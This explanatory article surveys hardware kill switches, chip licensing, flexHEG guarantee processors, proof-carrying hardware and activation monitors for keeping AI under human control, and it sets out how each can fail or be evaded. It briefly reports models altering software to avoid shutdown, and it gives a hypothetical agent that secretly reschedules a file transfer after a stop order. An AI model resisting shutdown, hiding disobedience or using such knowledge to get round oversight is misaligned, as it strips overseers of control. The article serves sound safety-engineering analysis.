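# Hardware kill switches and chips meant to stop AI systems from resisting human commands

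## What does it mean to build human command into hardware?

People have proposed two devices for keeping artificial intelligence (AI) under human command. One is a hardware kill switch, a physical or on-chip mechanism that stops or slows a machine without relying on the software running on it. The other is a command-enforcing chip, which would inspect what an AI system is about to do and block whatever humans have forbidden. The two have little in common technically, though public debate often conflates them because both build a human veto into circuitry. A kill switch has to detect a valid order to stop or a lapse in permission to run, and then cut something off. A command-enforcing chip has to classify every action as allowed or forbidden, so it needs some representation of the action and its consequences. Ordinary kill switches are standard in factories, but most of those designed for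 AI chips exist only as papers, simulations or circuit prototypes.

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission to propose legislation, calls for robots that people can stop but not for robots with built-in rules forbidding certain actions. Its annex includes a model licence that tells designers to build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)". Its recitals direct the best-known rules for obedient robots, the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws, at designers, producers and operators, "since those laws cannot be converted into machine code". The resolution doesn't explain why they can't be converted, but Asimov's own stories come close to an explanation.

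### From Asimov's laws to "Asimov chips"

Asimov worked out his Three Laws of Robotics in 1940 with his editor John W. Campbell, according to Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless obeying would break the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so would break either of the other two. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* dates the First Law to the story "Liar!" (May 1941) and the full set to "Runaround" (March 1942).

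Asimov's fictional robots carried these laws in the physical structure of their "positronic brains", which made the laws impossible for them to break. A robot could have broken a rule that was only in its instructions, much as a citizen can break the law. Clarke points out that under the Second Law, a robot appears bound to obey an order not to resist its own dismantling. AI researchers now call something like this corrigibility, the property of a system that does not resist correction or shutdown. But the First Law outranks the Second, so even in the fiction a robot could disregard an order to destroy itself if obeying would harm a human.

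Asimov's stories are mostly about how his laws fail, and *Asimov for lawmakers* (De Cooman and Petit, 2022) reminds legislators of this when they cite the laws. In one story that Clarke retells, a robot ordered to pull a bar "firmly" pulls with a robot's strength, bends the bar and ruins the control mechanism. In another, a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as injury and so tells people whatever they want to hear. A later novel raises the possibility that a robot's makers could define "human being" narrowly and leave some people outside the First Law's protection. In all of these, the circuitry works perfectly and the problem is the wording. Building a vague word into hardware makes it permanent but no clearer. Fiction isn't evidence about real machines, but this problem doesn't depend on anything fictional.

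The physicist Michio Kaku applied the idea to real robots. In an interview that Big Think recorded on 29 September 2010, he guessed that by the end of the century machines might be as smart as monkeys, able to form their own plans and under no compulsion to listen to people. At that point, he said, engineers should put a chip in their brains "to shut them off if they get murderous thoughts", and he mentioned Asimov's laws as a precedent. Kaku's chip combines a kill switch with a mechanism for recognizing forbidden thoughts, but he did not explain how a circuit would recognize them.

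Louis Del Monte, a physicist who had led microelectronics development at IBM and Honeywell, came closer to a design. His alarm at a 2009 Swiss experiment led him to write *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2014). Emerj's *Why We Must Hardwire AI* describes the experiment. Researchers programmed robots to search for food and to light a lamp when they found it, so that others could share. They repeatedly copied the programs of the most successful robots into the next generation. After about 50 generations, some robots had stopped cooperating, and by the 200th, none lit its lamp. Del Monte concluded that an advanced machine might develop an agenda of its own, and that rules in software would be no more reliable than laws and treaties, which people break all the time.

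He told Faggella (2015), in *Hard-Wired AI*, that he wanted the rules "in hardware, not software", using solid-state circuits that filter a machine's actions. He called these circuits "Asimov chips". Each would run through a decision tree with questions such as whether an action will harm a human being. According to Emerj, he conceded that some probability of error remains, and his example of success was a machine that shakes a person's hand and never crushes it. That example makes the proposal look more feasible than it is, because a sensor can measure grip force and a circuit can cap it. Whether an email or a piece of computer code will harm somebody depends on facts far away from the chip, which is the main reason it is so hard to build a chip that forbids harmful actions.

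In a 1951 BBC talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by turning off their power at strategic moments. Cutting the power doesn't require the circuit to make any judgement, and nearly all recent engineering takes this approach.

### Why hardware appeals

Large AI models run on AI accelerators, which are chips built to do the models' arithmetic at high speed, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres. The model itself is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and they determine how the model responds to an input. The file can be copied exactly, and a copy will run on any suitable hardware. A hardware kill switch acts on the accelerator and leaves the weights unchanged.

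Until recently, nearly all safeguards on AI models were software too: training that discourages certain behaviour, filters on inputs and outputs, and permissions that limit which files a model can open. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes a dilemma in setting permissions for an AI agent, a model that works on a computer by running commands and editing files. The agent is useful only if its operator grants it broad privileges, but it could misuse those same privileges. It also runs in the same body of software as the restrictions on it, so it may be able to change them. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton thesis, and *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026) start from the same problem. Malek cites evidence that models have already modified software to avoid a shutdown.

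A program can affect only the parts of a chip that the chip's designers have exposed to programs, for example through a memory address or a control register. If they expose nothing that governs the kill switch, no sequence of instructions can reconfigure it, however capable the model that writes them. This is an advantage over any software safeguard, but only if the designers have left no such opening. Ma and Forzani assume that they have left none, that the mechanism has no interface accessible to software, and that neither an AI system nor a human attacker can alter the circuits. Their experiments, on a simulated GPU, measure how far performance falls when the mechanism acts. They do not test whether a capable model could find an opening.

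In ordinary usage, "in hardware" also includes firmware, the low-level software stored on a device that runs its circuits and sits beneath the operating system. Firmware is useful because it can be changed on chips that already exist. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that existing AI chips could support a licensing scheme within a year if they have three fairly common features: a check that the firmware is genuine, protection against reinstalling an older version, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Public documentation suggests that Nvidia's H100 accelerator has all three. The paper acknowledges that such a scheme would remain open to physical attack without changes to the hardware. A bug in the firmware may also give an attacker an opening that a fixed circuit would not.

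### Faults, forgeries and attackers

Makers of industrial machinery have long wired stop buttons in a normally closed circuit, in which current flows through the button while the machine runs and pressing the button interrupts it. A cut wire also interrupts the current, so the machine stops. Engineers call this fail-safe design, meaning that a fault in the stop device leaves the machine stopped. The drawback is that the machine occasionally stops unnecessarily. If pressing the button sent a current instead, a cut wire would disable the button, and people might not discover the fault until an emergency.

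AI chip designers can choose between a trigger and a dead-man's switch. A trigger is an authenticated message that orders a running chip to stop or slow down, so the chip keeps running if somebody blocks the message. A dead-man's switch stops the chip unless permission keeps arriving, so blocking the messages stops the chip. Each permission is a licence, a signed message that lets the chip run for a limited amount of work or time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence that unlocks a set number of operations or memory transfers, after which the chip shuts down or drops to a reduced capacity. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) prefers the dead-man's switch because a stolen chip may be in an unknown place, shielded and off the internet, where no "off" signal can reach it.

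Triggers and licences both need proof of origin, or anyone could halt a data centre or keep a stolen chip running. With a digital signature, the authority signs each message with a private key that only it holds, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key can only verify signatures, so an attacker who reads it out of the chip cannot use it to forge messages. With shared-key authentication, the authority and the chip hold the same secret key, and the chip accepts only messages that carry a code computed with that key. Anyone who extracts the key from the chip can forge messages to it.

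Petrie uses signatures in the main design and suggests shared keys for some backup circuits, in case quantum computers break the signature scheme. Forzani relies on a stored secret key. Neither method alone stops an attacker who records a genuine message and resends it later, so Petrie's chip issues a fresh random number that each licence must match, and Forzani's uses a counter to detect old messages.

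The security of these designs depends on the threat model, which specifies who might attack a device and with what access and abilities. Petrie mainly considers a well-funded private group, such as a clandestine billion-dollar project, that has the chips and the expertise to tamper with them and is trying to unlock 10,000 or more. A hostile state is the harder case. Ma and Forzani consider an AI agent with broad access to the host computer, a malicious human who may have physical access, or both together, but they assume that nobody can alter the circuits. Evidence that a design works against one of these threats is therefore weak evidence that it works against the other. For example, a lock that stops thieves from using a chip does not stop a model from misbehaving on a properly licensed chip whose owner renews the licence every day.

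The licensing designs mainly aim to prevent theft, diversion and other unauthorised use of chips. When the concern is the AI system itself, the event to prevent is loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines this as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Under the definition in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, control is lost when the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted outcome. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts the wording of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which requires the system to be operating outside anyone's control. RAND's definition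 suits the study of kill switches best because it covers the failure of oversight as a whole, and a switch is only one instrument of oversight.

### Five steps from problem to shutdown

The circuit is a small part of what has to work for a kill switch to stop an AI system. In November 2026 Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji wrote *AI Kill Switches*, a short guide for policymakers, some of whom have recently proposed making such switches compulsory. It describes possible switches at many levels, from a single chip to a whole data centre or a network. Each has an owner with the technical means to use it, who may not be the developer of the AI system. Before anyone gives an order, somebody has to know where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism, and how to reach them. Afterwards somebody has to verify that the intervention worked.

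Every kill switch, whatever its design, depends on five steps:

1. Detection: someone notices the problem.
2. Decision: someone with the authority decides to stop the machine.
3. Delivery: the order reaches the device.
4. Action: the device stops or slows the machine.
5. Effect: stopping that machine stops the harm.

If p₁ is the probability that detection succeeds, and each later p is the probability that its step succeeds given that the earlier ones have, then the whole chain works with probability p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅. To take invented numbers, if the device never fails and each of the other four steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, the shutdown succeeds about 66 per cent of the time. Improving the device's reliability from 99 per cent to 99.99 per cent would add less than one percentage point to the chance of a successful shutdown.

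Action is the only step that hardware can secure by itself, and then only against the attackers in its threat model.

Hardware can partly secure the delivery of a stop order. Authentication keeps out forged orders but cannot ensure that a genuine one arrives, and Ma and Forzani expect that both AI systems and hostile humans may try to intercept or block it. A dead-man's switch avoids this problem by stopping the chip unless its permission to run is renewed, but it can be slower to take effect. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not halt legitimate work. A chip whose licence has just been renewed could then run for days after the authority decides to stop it.

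Detecting a loss of control and deciding when to respond happen mostly outside the chip. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs of loss of control, and no clear thresholds in companies' safety frameworks for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Hardware can enforce a rule about who decides, for instance by accepting only licences that several independent parties have signed, but it cannot make the decision for them. Ma and Forzani mention that a detector on the chip itself, similar to Kaku's chip, might classify the model's behaviour, but they leave this to future progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models.

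A kill switch's effect depends on where the harm is coming from when the chip stops. The switch halts only the accelerators that contain it, so it does not affect a copy of the weights on other machines or an attack already under way elsewhere. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several broader switches at once.

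A command-enforcing chip would shorten this chain by handling detection, decision and action inside one device, before the harmful act. It would not have to send a message that someone could block or wait for an official to respond. Its success would depend on whether it can judge an action correctly.

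## Can a chip tell obedience from resistance?

Del Monte's filter circuit would check whether each action a machine is about to take will harm a human. In a factory robot, such a circuit could sit between the controller and the motors, where it could measure and limit the current that drives each movement. An AI accelerator has no comparable place for the circuit, because the accelerator doesn't carry out the AI system's actions.

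A language model writes in small units of text called tokens. For each token, the accelerator multiplies the numbers that represent the text so far by the model's weights, layer after layer, until it has a score for every token in the vocabulary. Ordinary software uses the scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and starts again. If the finished text is a command to delete a file, a different program runs the command after the accelerator has done its part, usually on the server's general-purpose processor.

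An accelerator multiplies matrices and moves data to and from memory. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the order and size of these operations depend on the model's design and the length of the text, and hardly at all on what the text means. An obedient answer and a disobedient one of the same length therefore use the same weights and operations, and only the values of the numbers differ. Many models are instead "mixtures of experts", in which the text determines which groups of weights process each token. A record of those choices would vary with the text, but it would not by itself show whether an answer obeyed an order. A large model usually runs across several accelerators, so each chip does only part of the calculation. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, observe that each accelerator in a cluster, taken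 alone, "may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications". Operators also process many users' requests in one batch, so a single multiplication can contribute to an obedient answer for one person and a disobedient answer for another.

### A file transfer that should have stopped

Suppose an AI agent is copying a company's customer records to an outside server, and an employee types "stop the transfer". An obedient agent ends the copying program and reports that the transfer has stopped. A disobedient agent does the same, but also schedules a new copying job, under an ordinary-sounding name, to start ten minutes later.

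| Where someone might look | What the record would show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator | Amount of computation, memory traffic, a slightly longer output from the disobedient agent | The order, the commands and their meaning |
| The network hardware | Destination, time and volume of each transfer | Whether anyone has forbidden the transfer, and the contents if they are encrypted |
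| The operating system | Every command, every opened file, the new scheduled job | Whether the new job breaks the order |
| The logs and conversation, read by a person | The order, the report and the commands side by side | The agent's reasons, unless it wrote them out |

The operating system's logs record the new job, but a legitimate nightly backup would leave much the same record. The new job is disobedient only because the employee had earlier typed an order to stop. A person can connect the order to the job, but might still have to ask whether "stop" meant for good or until the network was less busy. Engineers could feed the order and the logs to the chip, but a program able to compare them and judge whether the agent complied would itself be an AI model, and running it on a special chip would not improve its judgment.

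### Rules that a circuit can check

The employee could also have closed the network route to the outside server, which would have stopped both agents without anyone having to work out what either was trying to do.

Circuits are good at enforcing rules that compare a measurement with a stored value. A counter can limit the amount of computation, and a clock can limit its speed. A circuit can compare a network destination with a list of permitted addresses, or check the signature on a licence. But a permitted server can forward a file somewhere else, and a slowed model can still write a harmful message.

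No measurement on the chip corresponds to harm, deception or disobedience. Harm depends on consequences, which often occur far away and later. A false statement is deceptive only if the speaker means to mislead, and whether an action disobeys an order depends on what the order meant. In *A Reader's Response to "Hard-Wired AI"* (2015), a reply to Del Monte's proposal, the writer Charles Culpepper doubted that an explicit definition of ethics exists or ever could. The case against the filter circuit doesn't depend on that claim, because even a perfect definition of harm would be useless to a circuit without the facts to apply it.

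People can often replace a rule that needs judgement with a cruder one that a circuit can check. For example, "Do not leak the customer records" can become "send nothing outside this building". The cruder rule is enforceable, but it also blocks a lot of legitimate work.

Some questions fall in between, such as what kind of computation a cluster is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers using signals such as power draw, network bandwidth and memory bandwidth have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against an operator who disguises the work. Telling AI training from other computing is also far easier than telling an obedient answer from a disobedient one, because training leaves a physical signature.

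### What Rice's theorem rules out

Suppose someone managed to define a forbidden behaviour exactly, for example "outputs a command to send a file after the input has contained a stop order". A chip might then inspect each program before running it and reject any that could behave this way. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that limits any such inspection.

Rice's theorem concerns what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it returns for each possible input. It does not cover how the program is written or how long it runs. A property of what programs compute is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. The theorem is that, for any non-trivial property of this kind, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it.

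The proof rests on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. Take any non-trivial property P, and assume that a program which never returns anything lacks P. (If it has P, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Choose some program Q that has P. Now, for any program M and input x, build a new program N that works as follows:

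1. N receives an input y.
2. N runs M on x and throws away the result.
3. N runs Q on y and returns whatever Q returns.

If M halts on x, N computes what Q computes, so N has P. If M never halts on x, N never gets past the second step and returns nothing, so it lacks P. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program has P could therefore be used to determine whether M halts on x, which contradicts Turing's result.

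This rules out a general checker of program behaviour, but a chip can still enforce a limit of a trillion operations by counting them. A checker can also classify many programs correctly and return "don't know" for the rest. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. An accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory has a finite number of possible states, so exhaustive checking is possible in principle, but there are about 2 to the power of 640 billion states, which is too many to check in practice.

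Petrie and Aarne consider it unclear how much Rice's theorem matters for accelerators. A chip that logs each operation as it happens does not need to predict which way a program will branch, and a language model's calculation of a single token always finishes. Agents are harder because they can write new programs and run them for as long as their operators allow. Even for agents, a command-enforcing chip would fail for lack of a usable definition and the relevant facts well before the theorem became an obstacle.

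Chip designers can get around the theorem by making the chip reject every program that does not come with a proof of its good behaviour. The chip then only has to check the proof, which is a mechanical task. However, it also rejects safe programs for which nobody has found a proof.

### Hardware that runs only proved programs

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro built a safety programme on "provably compliant hardware", which *Provably safe systems* (2023) defines as hardware that provably meets a formal specification. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key, a plane that won't fly into buildings and a GPU that won't run unproved code.

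The GPU would accept only proof-carrying code, a concept from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Humans, with help from AI, write a specification of what the program must and must not do. An AI system then writes the program and a formal proof that it meets the specification. A checker on the chip runs the program only if every step of the proof is valid.

The scheme relies on proofs being much harder to find than to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so the search can be enormous. Checking is quick. One verifier for the proof system MetaMath is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. The chip therefore does not need to trust whoever wrote the proof. Even if a hostile AI system wrote it, any invalid step would fail the check. For the same reason, Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and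 the proof but never the checker.

Such a chip could enforce any rule that people can state formally. The proposal counts "nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials" as easy to state and "don't drive humanity extinct" as much harder, and it suggests starting with the easier rules. "Stop the transfer" falls somewhere between. A proof could show that a particular copying program ends within one second of an authenticated stop message, but it could not show that an agent will do whatever the employee meant unless somebody first turned that meaning into a formula.

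The chip would probably also block today's AI models. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the proved programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. They hoped to use mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what a network has learned, to extract that knowledge and rewrite it as ordinary code that a proof could cover.

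Leading interpretability teams have since moved away from seeking that kind of complete understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it can solve directly. Lindsey (2026) explains a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team's main aim had been to understand fully how neural networks work, but it now prioritizes research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. AI systems have become far better at finding proofs since 2023, but nobody has a way to turn a frontier language model into code that those proofs could cover.

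Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only their approach guarantees control. They reason from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property of a finite machine has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This holds in principle if the axioms describe every state of the machine. In practice, the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find, so a failed search doesn't show that the machine is unsafe. A successful proof covers only a mathematical model of the chip, not the physical chip. Tegmark and Omohundro list this gap as an open problem, along with proving that a chip's sensors would detect every physically possible attack.

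### A second processor beside the accelerator

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would leave accelerators to run neural networks and add a second processor to supervise them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) outlines a design in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds the accelerator, its memory and a small "guarantee processor". This processor sits between the accelerator and everything outside the enclosure, and has access to all data and instructions passing in either direction. Its firmware can be set to enforce rules on what the accelerator does.

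Petrie and Aarne call the strongest version an interlock. All data and instructions must pass through it to reach the accelerator, so it can block them without relying on the accelerator's own circuits. One way to build it is to replace the network interface controller, which connects each accelerator to the data-centre network.

The enclosure protects the guarantee processor from physical tampering. For instance, a conductive mesh in its walls changes its electrical properties when cut. The device could then destroy the accelerator with a voltage surge from stored charge or with nanothermite, which burns very hot. But Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

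The guarantees are "flexible" because authorised parties can change the rules after the chips are in use. The guarantee processor accepts new firmware only if enough members of a fixed group, say five out of seven, have signed it, so no single government or company can rewrite the rules.

The rules proposed so far depend on things that can be measured, not on whether a particular output is harmful or whether a model has followed an order. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo that called for research funding, lists limits on the total computation and the amount of data in a training run, a requirement for an unexpired licence, and encryption that lets model weights run only on approved devices. Another rule would require large training runs to include a standard set of tests. The chip could confirm that the tests took place, but whether they caught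 a disobedient model would depend on how good the tests were.

Even counting operations takes care when many chips work together. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 more and returns the result to A with a total of 3,000. If A added that total to its own, it would count its 2,000 operations twice and record 5,000 instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne solve this with a log that has a separate entry for every accelerator. Each message carries the sender's log, and the receiver keeps the higher figure for each entry. A log for a million accelerators takes up about 30 megabytes, much less than the gigabytes they normally exchange.

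An operator might also try to split one huge training run into several permitted ones. The guarantee processor could counter this by delaying when a new run can use data from earlier runs. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, an operator would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷. This control is exact and useful, and it requires no information about what the model is for.

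The guarantee processor could check more complicated claims by requiring developers to declare each operation and then recomputing a random sample. It could also classify undeclared work by its general pattern, but Petrie and Aarne warn that this could flag permitted work or miss forbidden work. An operator who didn't mind being caught could keep altering a forbidden workload until the classifier passed it. Petrie and Aarne also suggest running a language model inside the secure hardware to review the logs. This reviewer might spot the disobedient agent's second copying job, since it could read the order and the commands together. But the language model, which can make mistakes, would then determine what counted as disobedience, and the hardware would only protect its decision from interference.

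Most of this has only been proposed. The 2024 memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, and Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, which measures power use in fine detail. They estimate that accelerators with built-in guarantees would take roughly four to eight years to displace others in frontier AI development after a manufacturer starts work. Ansari says on-chip counting of operations still requires research and development. He also calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure and notes that no published work addresses how much the accelerator would slow down if that processor handled all its traffic.

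### Reading the model's internal activity

An accelerator's operations look much alike whatever the model is doing, but the numbers it processes vary. As a model processes text, each layer produces numbers called activations, which contain information about what the model is computing. A monitor on the chip might therefore detect disobedience in the activations before the model writes a command. Such a monitor would be the closest modern counterpart to Kaku's chip for detecting murderous thoughts.

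The simplest such monitor is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold, which a circuit could easily do. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to earn credit for a task. Goodfire's probes detect this signal in real time. Single neurons can also serve as detectors without any training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than trained classifiers.

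Other tools turn activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewarded both models according to how closely the rebuilt activation matched the original. Applied to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method exposed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Because the training does not directly reward true descriptions, the team checked its findings with independent methods. Both trained models also start as copies of the model under study, so a monitor of this kind would need computing power on the scale of that model, far more than a small circuit could supply.

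Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss more of what it is doing. He thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), a primer from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops.

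A chip that relies on a learned classifier takes on that classifier's errors, and published figures give an idea of their size. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 assessed the safety of each conversation straight after responding. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. The method looks for misuse by people in the conversation, not in the model's activations. It would guard poorly against disobedience, because a model that hid its disobedience could hide it in the assessment too.

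Suppose, though, that a chip could detect disobedience with the same error rates, and that one action in 10,000 was disobedient. These conditions are invented and probably generous. In a million actions, the chip would block 78 of the 100 disobedient ones and miss 22. It would also block 1 per cent of the 999,900 obedient actions, or about 10,000. Fewer than 1 in 100 blocked actions would be disobedient. Zhang and colleagues use their flags to help people decide which conversations to review, so a false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time. On a chip that blocks actions automatically, each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. Engineers could raise the threshold to reduce the interruptions, but the chip would then miss more disobedience.

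Building the classifier permanently into the chip would make matters worse. A probe fits the activations of one model, and developers replace their models every few months. Anyone who controls the weights can also rearrange them so that the model gives the same answers from different activations, which would make the old probe's output meaningless. A chip could guard against this by running only approved weights, which it can check exactly. But it would still need a new probe for each approved model, so someone outside the chip would need a way to change what it treats as disobedience.

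## How would a chip that stops without permission work?

A chip that checks only whether it has permission to run has to verify a signature and compare a counter with zero, but not judge what the model does. Ansari considers Petrie's embedded off-switch the most detailed hardware kill switch design, and classes it as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

The design spreads thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks, across an AI accelerator. Each block is an independent dead-man's switch that guards a small piece of circuitry the chip needs to compute. No central circuit can switch on all the blocks.

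### From random number to stopped chip

When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero, so the logic it guards does not work. The chip gets permission as follows:

1. Each block generates a random 128-bit number, which cryptographers call a nonce because it should occur only once.
2. A small controller on the chip collects these numbers and sends them to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
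3. If the authority approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for each number.
4. The controller delivers each licence to the block that generated the number.
5. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own wiring, and checks that the licence matches its number. If both checks succeed, it adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation of the guarded logic reduces the allowance by one.
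7. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts that logic until a new licence arrives.

The guarded logic can be very simple. One of Petrie's examples is a switch that sends a data packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. When the allowance runs out, packets stop passing through the switch, and any calculation that needs them fails.

The location of the blocks matters because a chip can lose some of its parts and still be useful. Manufacturers already sell accelerators with a few defective units turned off. Petrie calls for an audit of the finished layout to confirm that every path for computation or data passes through several blocks.

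Only the blocks have to be trustworthy, because the controller, the server, the network and the owner can lose or corrupt a licence but can't create a valid one. The controller could therefore be an ordinary microcontroller of the kind Nvidia already builds into its chips.

### Why the authority withholds permission

Petrie chose a dead-man's switch because an order to stop might never reach a stolen chip. A thief would have to forge a signature to keep the chip running.

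Licensing also requires an attacker to get past thousands of blocks without damaging the logic beside them, whereas in computer security an attacker usually has to succeed only once. Petrie writes in one place that the attacker must defeat every block and in another that a majority would be enough. The actual number would depend on the chip's layout.

Anything that interrupts the supply of licences, such as a network failure or a fault in the authority's servers, also stops lawful users. If someone destroyed every copy of the private key, all the chips with the matching public key would stop for good, because nobody can change the key in their wiring. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places and emergency channels for licences, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices.

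### Half a per cent of the chip

The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of a security block. Petrie's main design uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), which engineers have fitted into fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds to 40,000 for the whole block. The random number generator adds little, since one published design needs only about 70 transistors.

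An Nvidia H100 has about 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up a small share of them:

40,000 × 10,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 per cent

This equals the share of the chip's area only if the blocks are packed as densely as the rest of the chip. Petrie expects layout to be a bigger problem than area, because engineers would have to fit thousands of extra circuits into a chip without delaying its signals. A flaw in the blocks could also stop a chip that its owner is entitled to use.

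Each block needs its own licence, so more blocks mean more messages. A 128-bit number takes up 16 bytes, so a chip with 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes per renewal. Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes fits a chip with closer to 1,000 blocks. Even 10 kilobytes of outgoing data could worry the owner of a data centre kept offline for secrecy, because random numbers look the same as encrypted secrets.

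### Could an old licence work again?

A licence is valid only for the random number that the authority signed. But if a block happened to generate a number that had come up before, anyone who had kept the old licence could use it again. To estimate the risk, Petrie first counts the licences that a million chips would receive over five years:

1,000 blocks × 1,000,000 chips × 2 licences a day × 1,825 days = 3.65 trillion

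The paper gives the result as about 36 trillion, which is ten times too high for these inputs. Using 10,000 blocks, as the paper does elsewhere, would give 36.5 trillion, so Petrie may have mixed up the two block counts.

The conclusion still holds after the correction. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible numbers, so the chance that a new one matches any of 3.65 trillion old ones is about 1 in 10²⁶. With 36.5 trillion old ones, the chance is about 1 in 10²⁵, and a machine that generated a billion new numbers every second would still take about 300 million years, on average, to find a match.

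The calculation assumes that the numbers are random. If a fault left only 40 of the 128 bits varying, there would be about 1.1 trillion possible numbers, fewer than the licences already issued. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness, so that the result stays unpredictable as long as one source works. Some blocks could use a permanent identity number combined with a counter instead of a random generator. With daily licences, a counter that lasts five years would need about 2,000 bits of memory that the chip can write only once.

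### How long the chip keeps running

Withholding a licence has no effect until the chip has used up its existing allowance. If a licence permits A operations and the guarded logic performs r operations per second, the licence lasts A ÷ r seconds. If the owner renews only when the allowance runs out, this is also the longest the authority would have to wait for a busy chip to stop. With a one-day licence, the wait is up to 24 hours, or 12 hours on average if the authority is equally likely to decide at any time. With a 30-day licence, the wait is up to 30 days, or 15 days on average.

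Shorter licences would stop chips sooner but leave lawful users more exposed to network failures, so Petrie favours licences that last for days. In a week, 10,000 accelerators that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than half of the 10²⁵ above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Training runs fall short of a chip's peak speed, but a week's delay could still allow a lot of training.

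The allowance is a fixed amount of computing, so a chip running at a quarter of its normal load would take four times as long to use it up, and a chip left powered on but idle could keep it indefinitely. Refusing a licence therefore limits how much more computing the chip can do, but doesn't guarantee that it will stop by a particular date.

### Licensing through firmware

Manufacturers could add a weaker form of licensing to existing chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a firmware version called offline licensing. It relies on security features that the H100 appears to have already, and the owner can load licences in advance, so the chip needs no connection to the authority while it runs.

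Each licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and a permitted number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. When the chip starts, the firmware checks the signature and the chip's identity. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the licence number in permanent memory, so that nobody can reuse the licence, and starts counting down the permitted cycles. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At two billion cycles per second, that would last just under six days.

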